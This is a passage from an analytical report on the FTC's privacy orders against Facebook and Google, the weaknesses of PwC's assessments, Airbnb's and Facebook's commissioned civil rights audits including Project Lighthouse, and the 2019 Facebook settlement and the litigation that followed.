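| Not to misrepresent how far users can control their information | Facebook's settings misled users about how to keep their data from apps that their friends used |
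| Not to misrepresent what third parties can obtain | Facebook promised to end apps' access to friends' data from 2014, but some apps kept it until June 2018 |
| To run a privacy programme reasonably designed to address risks | Facebook punished developers who broke its privacy rules less severely if they brought in significant revenue |
| To get express consent before sharing beyond a user's settings | No charge |

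The consent rule had looked like the strongest protection in the order. One likely reason it was absent from the charges is that it contained an exception. Facebook didn't need a user's consent for sharing that another authorised user had initiated, as long as the sharing stayed within the first user's settings. A friend who installed an app could count as having initiated the sharing. Users could turn this sharing off, but Facebook left it on by default and kept the control apart from its main privacy settings. Facebook could therefore argue that it was complying with the order while it continued a practice that the FTC had described in its complaint.

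Facebook also did little to check how developers used the data. Sandy Parakilas, who had worked on its developer platform, told the *Guardian* in 2018 that he had tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade executives to use the company's contractual right to audit developers. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook took inadequate steps against apps it knew were violating its policies.

### What PricewaterhouseCoopers tested

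Like Google, Facebook hired PwC as its assessor. PwC had to test the privacy programme as Facebook had defined it. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described that programme as nine "assertions" (management's statements about what the programme did) supported by 61 controls. A control is a procedure meant to reduce a risk, such as training new employees before they can see users' data.

PwC's assessment excluded companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. The FTC has redacted their names, but Facebook bought WhatsApp during this period. FTC staff were reading the reports, since they noticed the problem and asked in both 2015 and 2017 about acquisitions. When they wanted PwC to verify what it had covered in 2015, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC.

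The assessor did find a problem in one disputed case, Facebook's sharing of data with phone makers. For about a decade Facebook let device manufacturers, including Apple, BlackBerry, Microsoft and Samsung, retrieve data about users and their friends to build Facebook features into their products. The *New York Times* counted at least 60 such deals, according to *Facebook under scrutiny over data sharing after NYT report* (2018). Manufacturers had to go through certification before they got access.

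In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC tested Facebook's data-sharing arrangements with Microsoft and BlackBerry's maker. It found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had monitored whether the two companies followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). PwC warned that without such monitoring, software that applied users' privacy settings wrongly was harder to detect.

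Facebook responded by changing the control. For the next two assessments, according to MLex, PwC tested whether manufacturers had agreed to Facebook's data policy, and it reported no cases in which the control had failed. But manufacturers could agree to the policy and then ignore it, so the criticism could disappear from the reports without Facebook monitoring the manufacturers any more closely. This account is fairly reliable because much of it comes from Facebook's October 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden. Until then the public had seen only redacted reports.

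Facebook argued that the manufacturers were service providers acting on its behalf, and the order did not count such providers as third parties. The replacement control matched the order's requirement that Facebook bind its service providers to privacy protections by contract. But the order also required "reasonable steps" to choose and keep providers capable of protecting the data, and it is hard to see how Facebook could do that without checking on them. There is no public evidence that manufacturers misused the data they received, though a lack of monitoring would make misuse harder to find.

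PwC concluded overall that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" from February 2015 to February 2017. The Daily Herald quoted this conclusion in *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*, an analysis published after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018. Kogan had collected most of the data in 2014, during the previous assessment period, which PwC had also passed, although several news reports placed the collection in the later period. Facebook learned in December 2015, within the later period, that he had passed data on, and quietly asked him and Cambridge Analytica to delete it.

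By contrast, PwC told Facebook in June 2019 that it couldn't complete its work for the 2017 to 2019 report, but that if it had, it would have concluded that the controls were not sufficiently effective. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC found faults in how Facebook authorised developers, trained employees, vetted new products and handled privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders.

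It seems more likely that PwC applied a tougher test once Congress, journalists and the FTC were examining the same programme than that Facebook's controls got worse after 2017. Parakilas's account and PwC's 2013 finding suggest that weak oversight of outside companies was an old problem. Either way, the adverse finding came more than a year after the scandal, when the FTC was already close to a settlement.

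### Why an assessment is not an audit

Megan Gray, an FTC lawyer who had been a staff contact for the Safari case, wrote the most detailed criticism of these reports, in a personal capacity. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) argued that Google and Facebook had chosen an especially forgiving form of examination, the attestation. It relies on management's assertions, a weakness that Waldman also identified, so the assessor can end up certifying a programme as reasonable because management asserts that it is.

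She quotes a security expert who compares the process to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, says how tall it is and jumps over it, and the certifier confirms the jump. Another expert she cites says an assessor might check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak one.

Google's assessment had seven points, including having a written programme, assigning staff to it, assessing risks and adjusting the programme when the business changed. The points closely follow the components listed in the FTC's order, so the assessor confirmed little more than that Google had something in place for each component. The evidence included a published privacy policy, training for some employees and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy problem arose.

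The omissions in the redacted reports that Gray read would have mattered more to users. She found no sign that the assessors had traced where personal data went inside or outside the companies, which is usually central to a privacy audit. The assessors apparently didn't check whether users understood what they had agreed to, or whether the companies kept privacy promises made outside their official policies. Google's first report covered the period of the Safari tracking, but the public version didn't mention the tracking.

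Gray couldn't see the redacted passages or the contracts between the companies and their assessors, which may have contained some of what she found missing. She also thought that a well-designed attestation, with detailed criteria, would look very much like an audit. So the attestation format was less of a problem than Facebook's and Google's freedom to choose what the assessor measured. Accountants had already published a detailed set of privacy criteria, but both companies used customised checklists.

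The FTC had led the public to expect much more. When a commenter asked for random, unannounced audits of Facebook, the FTC answered that the assessor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had "adequately protected" users' information for the full two years. David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, predicted that Google and Facebook would have to rebuild their businesses to take privacy into account. In 2019 he told MLex, referring to the orders, that "we probably would write them differently" now. The law professor Chris Hoofnagle, in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, had warned that many policymakers thought assessments were as rigorous as formal audits, and that this belief let both the FTC and the companies present assessments as an effective tool.

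Gray thought that even under the existing orders, the FTC could have rejected narrow reports or demanded internal documents that called a company's compliance into question. The orders required companies to keep those documents. For future orders, she proposed that the FTC hire and direct the assessors while the company pays. An FTC spokeswoman said only that the paper represented Gray's personal opinion.

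Ireland's data protection regulator had shown that closer scrutiny was possible by carrying out its own audit of Facebook in 2011 and 2012. Gray counts 45 specific changes that the regulator required. After the audit, in autumn 2012, Facebook switched off facial recognition for users in the EU but kept it in the United States, where the FTC's order didn't mention it. This difference is good evidence that the Irish audit constrained Facebook's use of facial recognition, but the audit didn't end apps' access to friends' data in time to stop Kogan.

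### The case for the orders

Defenders of the orders can point to new staff and procedures. When Facebook announced its settlement in 2011, it also named two chief privacy officers, one for policy and one for products. Its 2015 letter describes a team from several departments that reviewed privacy risks, staff within engineering groups who had to raise problems, and annual "privacy summits" to update the programme. Facebook also added a control that year for the privacy risks of acquisitions.

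There is good evidence that these arrangements existed, since PwC tested some of them and FTC staff asked detailed questions about them, but the evidence that they changed products is much weaker. Facebook wrote the descriptions for a regulator that could penalise it, and the FTC redacted most of the specifics. The public documents don't identify a profitable product that a review stopped or a launch that it delayed because of users' privacy. The companies might also have appointed some of the staff without an order. Google, for example, appointed a director of privacy for its engineering and product teams in October 2010, five months before its settlement, although it was already under heavy criticism over Buzz.

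Emails that the FTC released contain better evidence of influence. In December 2015 Facebook showed FTC staff its drafts of new terms and a new privacy policy for WhatsApp. Less than three weeks later it sent revised versions, which it said reflected some of the staff's feedback. Few companies without an order would show a regulator an unpublished policy. But the FTC removed the details of the changes, so we can't tell whether they were important. When WhatsApp published the new policy in August 2016, it began to share users' phone numbers with Facebook and gave existing users 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising. Facebook's first email about the drafts already mentioned user consent and control, so the FTC may not have prompted the opt-out.

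Facebook did make one costly change that would have mattered greatly to users. In April 2014 it announced that it would restrict apps' access to data about users' friends, though it gave existing apps another year. The order may have contributed, but internal documents that a British parliamentary committee published in December 2018 suggest strong commercial motives. They repeatedly link a developer's access to friends' data with the developer's financial value to Facebook. Facebook replied that the documents were selective and misleading. Even so, the exceptions it made for some apps are hard to reconcile with a change made mainly to protect users.

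The orders' clearest benefit was the legal power they gave the FTC to penalize later violations. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 depended on its 2012 order. But that power did little for users until the FTC used it. According to EPIC, the FTC received many complaints about Facebook between 2012 and 2018 and never charged it with a violation. EPIC had filed many of those complaints and had an interest in their success, but the lack of any charge is a matter of record. On 26 March 2018, nine days after newspapers reported what Cambridge Analytica had done, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook.

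## Audits that Airbnb and Facebook commissioned themselves (2016 to 2026)

Airbnb in 2016 and Facebook in 2018 commissioned reviews after complaints about how their services treated Black people and other minorities. Both companies chose Laura Murphy, a former legislative director of the American Civil Liberties Union, as their reviewer, and both could reject her advice. No order required these reviews, whereas the assessors whom Google and Facebook hired under their FTC orders at least had to report to a regulator.

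### The experiment on Airbnb

In 2015 Airbnb hosts saw a guest's name, and often a photo, before deciding whether to accept a booking. That July three Harvard researchers tested how much the name affected hosts' responses (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017, *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*). They created twenty guest accounts that had no photos and differed only in name. Ten names were distinctively Black and ten distinctively white, according to birth records and a survey. The researchers asked about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington whether a listing was free on a weekend about eight weeks away, choosing at random which account wrote to each host.

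Hosts accepted about 50% of the guests with white names and 42% of those with Black names. This gap of 8 percentage points means that Black guests got 16% fewer acceptances. The gap was similar for cheap and expensive listings, for Black and white hosts, and for spare rooms and whole homes. But it disappeared among hosts who had recently had a Black guest, which suggests that only some hosts discriminated. Hosts who discriminated lost an estimated $65 to $100 in rent for each Black guest they turned away.

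Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences between hosts can't explain the result. The names may have suggested social class as well as race, though. The guests were also all newcomers without reviews, so the gap could be smaller for experienced travellers. The researchers had hoped for about 10,000 responses, but Airbnb shut down their accounts.

### The 2016 review

The researchers posted their results in December 2015. Over the following months, Black travellers described similar refusals under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, a rejected guest named Gregory Selden sued, and California's civil rights agency filed a complaint. Airbnb announced Murphy's review in June 2016, and she finished it in September. The review was not very independent, since she worked with a group of senior staff from Airbnb's own departments. *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build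 Inclusion* (Murphy, 2016) reported that the company's research had generally confirmed that minorities had more trouble booking, but gave no figures.

The table lists the main promises and what happened, according to Airbnb's *Three Year Review* (2019) and the company's later data. Instant Book lets guests who meet a host's general conditions book without the host's approval.

| Promise in 2016 | What Airbnb did | Effect on guests |
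|---|---|---|
| Make every user accept a pledge against bias | Required it from November 2016 and shut out over 1 million people who declined | Not measured |
| Offer a million listings through Instant Book by January 2017 | Passed the target; nearly 70% of more than 6 million listings by July 2019 | Hosts can't refuse a guest at the time of booking |
| Experiment with making guests' photos less prominent | Hid photos until the host accepts, from October 2018 | Closed about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests |
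| Find a place for guests who face discrimination | Made 6,045 offers by March 2019 | 512 guests accepted |

Airbnb had a commercial reason to expand Instant Book, and the number of listings that used it had already more than doubled in the year before the review. The change to photos is more likely to have constrained the company. In 2016 Murphy agreed with Airbnb that photos should stay, arguing that guests shouldn't have to hide "behind curtains of anonymity". Airbnb changed its position two years later, under continuing criticism.

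One of the critics was Benjamin Edelman, who had led the experiment (and is not the Lauren Edelman who wrote *Working Law*). In *Response to Airbnb's Report on Discrimination*, he called for hiding both names and photos until a host had accepted. He also asked Airbnb to publish its own data and lift its ban on test accounts, which prevented other researchers from repeating his work. He also objected to Airbnb making users take disputes to private arbitration. The company used that rule to keep Selden's case out of court, and a federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 2021.

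Early evidence did not show that the reforms reduced discrimination. Edelman's *Updated Research on Discrimination at Airbnb with Jessica Min* lists eight studies with data from 2015 to 2017, all of which found minority guests at a disadvantage. In one, researchers sent requests from guests with and without disabilities between June and November 2016. Airbnb's new non-discrimination policy took effect partway through and made no significant difference to hosts' answers. In three other tests, hosts accepted guests with Black names 19, 22 and 11 percentage points less often than guests with white names. The 11-point gap is the most recent, from summer 2017, but the tests covered different cities and only a few hundred listings each, so it isn't good evidence of progress. All eight studies predate the change to photos.

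### Project Lighthouse

A California regulator made Airbnb start measuring acceptance by race. In April 2017, Airbnb settled the state's complaint with an agreement that would run for at least two years, according to Skift's *Airbnb Settles Race Discrimination Complaint in California* (2017). The agreement let the state test hosts who had three or more listings and a discrimination complaint against them. Airbnb also had to send the state acceptance rates for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian guests every six months, as BuzzFeed News reported in *Airbnb Will Cooperate With Regulators Looking To Root Out Racists*. It promised "statistically significant" improvement within a year and a half, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Airbnb Anti-Discrimination Agreement* (2017). The reports went to the state, and no public evidence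 shows whether Airbnb kept that promise.

In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, a system for measuring racial gaps across the United States, which it developed with the advocacy group Color Of Change. It measures perceived race, because a host who discriminates acts on what a guest appears to be. Airbnb's anti-discrimination team, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain the method:

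1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's bookings hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs or removes details until each guest's record matches those of at least k − 1 other guests, a standard called k-anonymity. Otherwise, if only one guest had one acceptance and two rejections, anyone who knew this could find that guest's record.
3. It sends first names and photos, in encrypted form, to an outside partner, which assigns a perceived race to each pair.
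4. It alters some of the answers so that every group of matching records contains at least p different perceived races. If everyone in a group appeared to be Black, knowing that a guest belonged to it would reveal how the partner had classified that guest.

In the team's simulations, these steps increased the smallest detectable change by up to 20%, which larger samples can offset. Privacy experts from several outside groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave feedback on the method.

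Airbnb has published results twice, in December 2022 and December 2024. They give the booking success rate, the share of guests who get a confirmed reservation after clicking "Reserve". These are the figures in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024):

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
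| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

In its first announcement, Airbnb gave the 2021 rate for Latino guests as 94.4%, but Fortune (2022) reported 93.4% at the time, so the higher figure is probably a misprint.

Between 2021 and 2023, the share of Airbnb booking attempts that failed dropped from 8.6% to 5.2% for Black guests, a 40% reduction, and from 5.9% to 3.8% for white guests, a 36% reduction. The gap between the two groups, which measures actual outcomes, narrowed from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Roughly three-quarters of that narrowing came from a general improvement in booking reliability. If failures among Black guests had fallen only as fast as those among white guests, the gap would still have shrunk to about 1.7 points. Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail in 2021, and 37% more likely in 2023.

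Airbnb credits two changes in particular. It let more guests use Instant Book, and it made pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Neither change requires a biased host to behave differently. The rate also mixes Instant Book reservations, which were the majority in 2021, with requests that a host can refuse. Suppose that 60% of attempts by both Black and white guests went through Instant Book and always succeeded. The 2.7-point overall gap would then come from a 6.75-point gap among the requests that hosts decided (2.7 ÷ 0.4). If Instant Book's share rose to 80% and hosts discriminated as before, the overall gap would fall to 1.35 points (6.75 × 0.2), close to the actual 2023 figure. Guests would still be better off, since fewer would need a host's permission. Airbnb's update doesn't give separate rates for Instant Book and host-reviewed requests, so we can't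 tell whether hosts now discriminate less.

The results of hiding photos are also puzzling. Airbnb found that it had closed less than half a percentage point of the gap, or about a fifth of it. That implies a gap of roughly 2.5 points at most in 2018, yet it was 2.7 points in 2021. The mix of travellers may have changed during the pandemic, or the gap may have widened for some other reason. Hosts could still see first names. Black and Latino guests also had fewer reviews, which makes a booking less likely to succeed, though earlier refusals may be partly why.

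Airbnb has published no comparable rate from before the 2016 review, so no one can measure the effect of the whole programme. The 2.7 points are not comparable with the 8 points in the Harvard experiment, because the experiment covered only new guests' inquiries that hosts had to answer. The success rate also seems to include bookings that hosts later cancel, and Edelman had warned that hosts might do this.

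Airbnb has gone further in Oregon. After a settlement with Black residents who had objected to the display of names, it began in 2022 to show hosts only the initials of guests from the state until the host accepted the booking. This is close to what Edelman had proposed in 2016. Comparing Oregon with other states could show how much names matter, but Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024), still the newest on its website as of September 2026, gives no separate result for Oregon. Complaints also continue. Michelle (2026), in *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent*, reports a new lawsuit by a Black woman who alleges that a host in Georgia refused her because of her race.

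### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook's audit covered a much wider range of problems. Civil rights groups had complained for years about hate speech, attempts to mislead Black voters and discriminatory advertising. In May 2018, Facebook asked Murphy to investigate, and lawyers from the civil rights firm Relman Colfax joined her.

She published three reports. The first, in December 2018, was a short update that dealt mainly with voter suppression. By then Facebook had widened its ban on false voting information to cover, for example, claims that people could vote by text message. The second, in June 2019, examined Facebook's new ban on praise for white nationalism. The auditors thought the ban was too narrow because it missed posts that expressed white nationalist ideas without using the term "white nationalism". Facebook also promised a policy against interference with the 2020 census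 and set up a civil rights task force under Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer.

The third report, in July 2020, was far harsher. Facebook had exempted politicians from its fact-checking programme in 2019. In May 2020 it left up posts in which President Trump wrongly called the distribution of postal voting papers in Michigan and Nevada illegal, and one about protests in Minneapolis in which he wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". The auditors thought the posts broke Facebook's existing rules. They called the company's decisions on political speech "significant setbacks for civil rights" and feared they would outweigh its progress elsewhere.

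The audit was independent enough to embarrass Facebook, but it couldn't make the company reverse a decision. Sandberg replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. The company did agree to appoint a vice president for civil rights, and Roy Austin, a former Justice Department official, took the job in January 2021. The audit may not have been the only reason for the appointment, because hundreds of companies were boycotting Facebook's advertising in July 2020 and the organisers' demands included a senior civil rights executive.

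In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, counted 117 recommendations and commitments from the audit. It had carried out 65, was working on 42, was considering eight and had declined two. These figures measure outputs, and a training course counts the same as a rule on presidential speech. They don't show whether Black users saw less hate speech or had fewer posts removed by mistake.

Facebook could have measured some of those outcomes. In July 2020 NBC News reported that company researchers had in 2019 tested new rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who appeared to be white. Employees said managers told the researchers to stop this work and not share it. Facebook replied that it needed a consistent and ethical method first. In 2021 Meta described a way to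 estimate race while protecting privacy, but it doesn't appear to have published regular figures on moderation by race.

### The Myanmar assessment

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook users had spread hatred against them for years before that. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy that works for large companies, and published it in November 2018.

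BSR recommended that Facebook enforce its rules more strictly, adopt a formal human rights policy, provide data on enforcement in Myanmar and preserve evidence for prosecutors. Facebook took several of these steps. It had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018, up from two in early 2015. It adopted a human rights policy in March 2021 and has published yearly human rights reports since 2022. It had removed the army chief's account in August 2018, before the assessment came out, and it banned the army altogether after the February 2021 coup.

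The evidence on outcomes is much weaker. Facebook announced that it had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user complained, up from 13% a year earlier. Like the company's worldwide figures, this percentage does not measure how much hate speech it missed. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing violent hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before they could run. Eight advertisements are too few to establish a failure rate, but they should have been easy to catch, and Facebook had more reason to be careful in Myanmar than in any other country.

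Facebook also did little for the people already harmed. Rohingya refugees asked it to pay $1 million for education in their camps, about as much as it took in every six minutes in 2020. The company declined, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

### What survived at Meta in 2025

Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025 and ended fact-checking in the United States. The auditors had objected to exempting politicians from fact-checking, but that objection no longer applies there because no American's posts now go to fact-checkers. That month Meta also ended its supplier diversity programme and its requirement to consider diverse candidates for jobs, both of which had supported promises it made during the audit. It kept its rules against false voting information and census interference.

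Meta also kept its human rights policy and yearly reports. Its *Human rights report* for 2025 explains that the company now waits for user reports before acting on less severe violations. It "may" still search for hateful posts by default in countries in crisis, as it did in Libya. Meta has therefore kept part of the lesson from Myanmar, but it decides when to apply it. Meta says it assessed the risks of the January changes in advance and took account of safeguards such as user reports, but it gives no estimate of the changes' effect on hate speech. The report's survey of human rights risks mentions Myanmar only in a list of countries where Meta prepared for elections.

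### Did Airbnb simply have an easier problem?

Airbnb published a measure of what happened to guests, while Facebook mostly reported the steps it had taken. An obvious alternative explanation is that fairness cost Airbnb less, because Airbnb earns a fee when a booking succeeds, whereas Facebook gained no such revenue by removing a president's post. Airbnb believes that changes informed by Project Lighthouse supported hundreds of thousands of US bookings over two years, and Murphy wrote in the same update that the work was "good for business".

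The downside for Facebook was mainly political. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected ads from politicians to bring in less than 0.5% of its revenue in 2020. But that May, Trump signed an executive order against social media companies two days after Twitter put a fact-checking label on two of his posts.

Each company's choices also fit this explanation. Airbnb readily expanded Instant Book, but it kept the arbitration rule that protected it from lawsuits and hid names only in the state where it had settled a case. Facebook accepted new staff and narrow rules about voting but refused to apply its rules to Trump's posts the way the auditors wanted.

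Cost doesn't fully explain why Airbnb published its figures and Facebook didn't, however. Airbnb took a risk by publishing figures that a rejected guest's lawyer could quote and that showed its best-known reform had closed only a fifth of the gap. Facebook could have published the rates at which it disabled accounts by perceived race without losing any revenue. One likely reason is that California had required Airbnb to collect acceptance rates by race since 2017, whereas nobody had required Facebook to measure how its moderation affected different races. Meta later began to measure estimated race in the delivery of housing advertisements under a settlement with the Justice Department.

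## The second round of privacy orders against Facebook and Twitter (2019 to 2026)

The FTC's second orders against Facebook and Twitter went much further than its first ones. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of its 2012 order, including those behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and to follow new rules for 20 years. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020. Twitter accepted a similar order in May 2022, five months before Elon Musk bought the company.

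### What the FTC changed

The penalty equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. According to the FTC (2019), it was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any authority had previously imposed. But Facebook's share price rose slightly the day newspapers reported the amount, because the company had already warned investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion.

Most of the other terms addressed weaknesses in the 2012 order. The table compares the two orders, based on the FTC's announcement and its *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

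| Under the 2012 order | Under the 2019 order |
|---|---|
| The assessor could rely on management's assertions | The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and explain why it is sufficient |
| The assessment left out some companies that Facebook had bought | The privacy programme covers WhatsApp and Instagram |
| Facebook allegedly went easier on app developers who brought in revenue | Penalties for developers may depend only on the violation, the developer's malice or record, and the law |
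| No executive had to vouch for the privacy programme personally | Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify it every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for false statements |
| Sharing that a user's friend started needed no consent if it stayed within the user's settings | Unchanged |

Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. The committee approves the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can remove them. Zuckerberg therefore can't fire an officer who objects to a product, though he still controls more than half of the shareholders' votes.

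The compliance officers' main tool is the privacy review. Before Facebook launches or changes any product, it must assess the risks to users' data, check whether it has told users enough, and record its decision. If the risk is material, as with a product for children or one that uses health data, staff must write a longer statement, which has to list any safeguards Facebook knew about but didn't adopt and explain why. Each quarter the officers send these statements to Zuckerberg and the assessor, and the FTC can ask for copies.

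A few terms were simple bans. Facebook could no longer use phone numbers that people had given it for account security to target advertising. For users who had its "Tag Suggestions" setting, it also had to get express consent before creating new facial recognition templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face that let software recognise someone in a photo.

### The three-to-two vote

The three Republican commissioners, led by the chairman, Joe Simons, approved the settlement. They argued that a court would probably have imposed a far smaller penalty after years of litigation and might not have ordered any changes to the company's management. They also thought the new committee and certifications would end Zuckerberg's unilateral control over privacy decisions.

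Both Democratic commissioners dissented. Rohit Chopra argued that the settlement did not fix the cause of the violations, which was that Facebook earns more when it collects more data. He wrote that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and what to do with it, as long as it created a paper trail. He also objected that the FTC had let Zuckerberg and other executives off without properly investigating their personal responsibility. The settlement resolved all claims that the company, its officers or its directors had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including claims over violations the FTC didn't yet know about.

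Rebecca Slaughter would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. She welcomed parts of the new compliance system but doubted that it would deter Facebook without a larger penalty and real limits on its use of data. Timothy Kelly, the judge who approved the settlement, called the alleged conduct "stunning" and wrote that it raised doubts about whether US privacy law was adequate, but he deferred to the government's decision to settle.

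The majority was probably right about the size of the penalty, since no court had ever imposed a privacy penalty close to it. Chopra's criticism of the privacy reviews is also hard to answer. The order requires Facebook to control the risks it identifies but lets the company judge which safeguards are sufficient. The only advertising practice it prohibits is the use of phone numbers collected for security.

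### What Facebook did differently

The clearest changes followed the specific bans. Facebook told Reuters in December 2019 that it had stopped using phone numbers provided for security for advertising that June, shortly before the settlement. It also said it would stop using them to suggest friends, which the order didn't require.

In September 2019 Facebook began to replace Tag Suggestions, which had been on by default, with a facial recognition setting that users had to turn on. Slightly more than a third of daily users had done so by November 2021, when Meta announced that it would close the system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. The order required consent, so it probably contributed to the change in the default. But Facebook had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois, where a state law protects biometric data, so the closure can't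 be attributed to the order alone.

The effect of the privacy reviews is much harder to see. Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. It also said that the teams working mainly on privacy had grown from a few hundred people to more than 3,000, and that they reviewed over a thousand products, features and uses of data each month. These figures show that Meta built a large programme, but they don't include how many launches the reviewers stopped or what the company gave up as a result.

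A document that privacy engineers on Meta's advertising team wrote in 2021, and Motherboard published in April 2022, suggests that the programme had a serious technical limit. The engineers warned that they lacked enough control over how the company's systems used data to promise that they wouldn't use a particular kind of data for a particular purpose. Meta replied that the document didn't describe all its controls. The warning still matters because a reviewer can approve a product on the condition that it doesn't use certain data, but the condition achieves little if engineers can't enforce it.

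The reviews may be becoming less thorough. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta had internal plans to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for privacy. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people reviewing new or complex ones. That October it cut jobs in the department responsible for the reviews. The order requires a review of every new product but doesn't specify that a person must carry it out, so Meta may be able to automate reviews without breaching the order.

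The new rules for assessors did produce a different kind of report. PwC had passed Facebook's programme until the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but the first assessment under the new order found several gaps and weaknesses. The FTC thought their breadth and significance posed "substantial risks to the public". The FTC redacted most of the details, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. The assessment also covered only the programme's first 180 days, when some gaps were likely. That period ended in about April 2021, and the FTC didn't act on the assessment publicly until two years later.

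### The allegations of 2023

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking its promises again and proposed much stricter terms. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* describes two main failures.

One problem involved apps that people no longer used. In April 2018 Facebook promised to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user hadn't opened the app for 90 days. For some users, the sharing continued until June 2020. The other problem involved Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13 that was supposed to let them talk only to contacts their parents had approved. Coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Facebook fixed the last of these errors in July 2019. Meta replied that it had found, fixed and disclosed both problems itself.

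These allegations are weaker evidence than they first appear that the second order failed. The errors in Messenger Kids ended nine months before the order took effect, and the sharing of data with unused apps overlapped with it for only about two months. The allegations mostly show that the privacy programme under the 2012 order failed to catch false promises. The assessor's findings are the FTC's main evidence about the new programme.

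The FTC's proposal would have restricted the business itself, as the dissenters had wanted in 2019. Meta could have used data from people under 18 only for purposes such as running and securing its services, not to target advertising or train algorithms. It also would have needed the assessor to confirm that its privacy programme had no weaknesses before launching a new product, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Slaughter was one of the three commissioners who issued the proposal. Another, Alvaro Bedoya, voted to start the proceeding but questioned whether the alleged violations were closely enough related to the ban on profiting from minors' data.

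### Meta's challenge

Meta fought the proposal in two ways. One was a constitutional lawsuit, in which it argued that the FTC violated due process by acting as both prosecutor and judge (Insurance Journal, *Meta Loses Second Bid to Thwart FTC's Change to Privacy Pact*, 2024). The lawsuit initially went badly for Meta. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding and found that none of Meta's five constitutional claims was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024).

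Meta also argued that the 2019 settlement prevented the FTC from adding new restrictions on its own. In an unusual arrangement, the parties had attached the FTC's new order to a court order, which the court kept the power to interpret, modify and enforce. Meta's lawyer told the commissioners that the 2012 order had contained an agreement to modification and the new one didn't, according to the FTC's transcript (2024).

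The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) rejected Meta's objections to the agency's power to change the order. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became chairman less than a month later, concurred. But in May 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the trial court could hear Meta's claim. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the judges reasoned that the court order had effectively incorporated the FTC's terms.

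The ruling settled only which court could hear the dispute, and the litigation continues. In April 2026 the government argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). At a hearing in November, Meta's lawyer again argued that only the court could oversee the settlement, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports. The proposed restrictions have therefore never taken effect, and anyone who was 15 when the FTC proposed them is now an adult.

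State governments got results sooner by suing Meta themselves. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to nearly every US state and territory, which had accused it of hiding findings that its apps were addictive and of collecting young children's data. It will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and offer them a feed not personalised by an algorithm (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*). In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, in a case the state brought alone over false statements about privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

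### The suit against Facebook's directors

Shareholders tried to hold Facebook's leaders personally liable, which the FTC had not done. In a Delaware lawsuit that began in 2018, they accused Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of letting Facebook violate its 2012 FTC order. They also alleged that the board had agreed to a larger penalty so that the FTC wouldn't name Zuckerberg as a defendant. They wanted the defendants to reimburse the company for more than $8 billion in penalties and legal costs.

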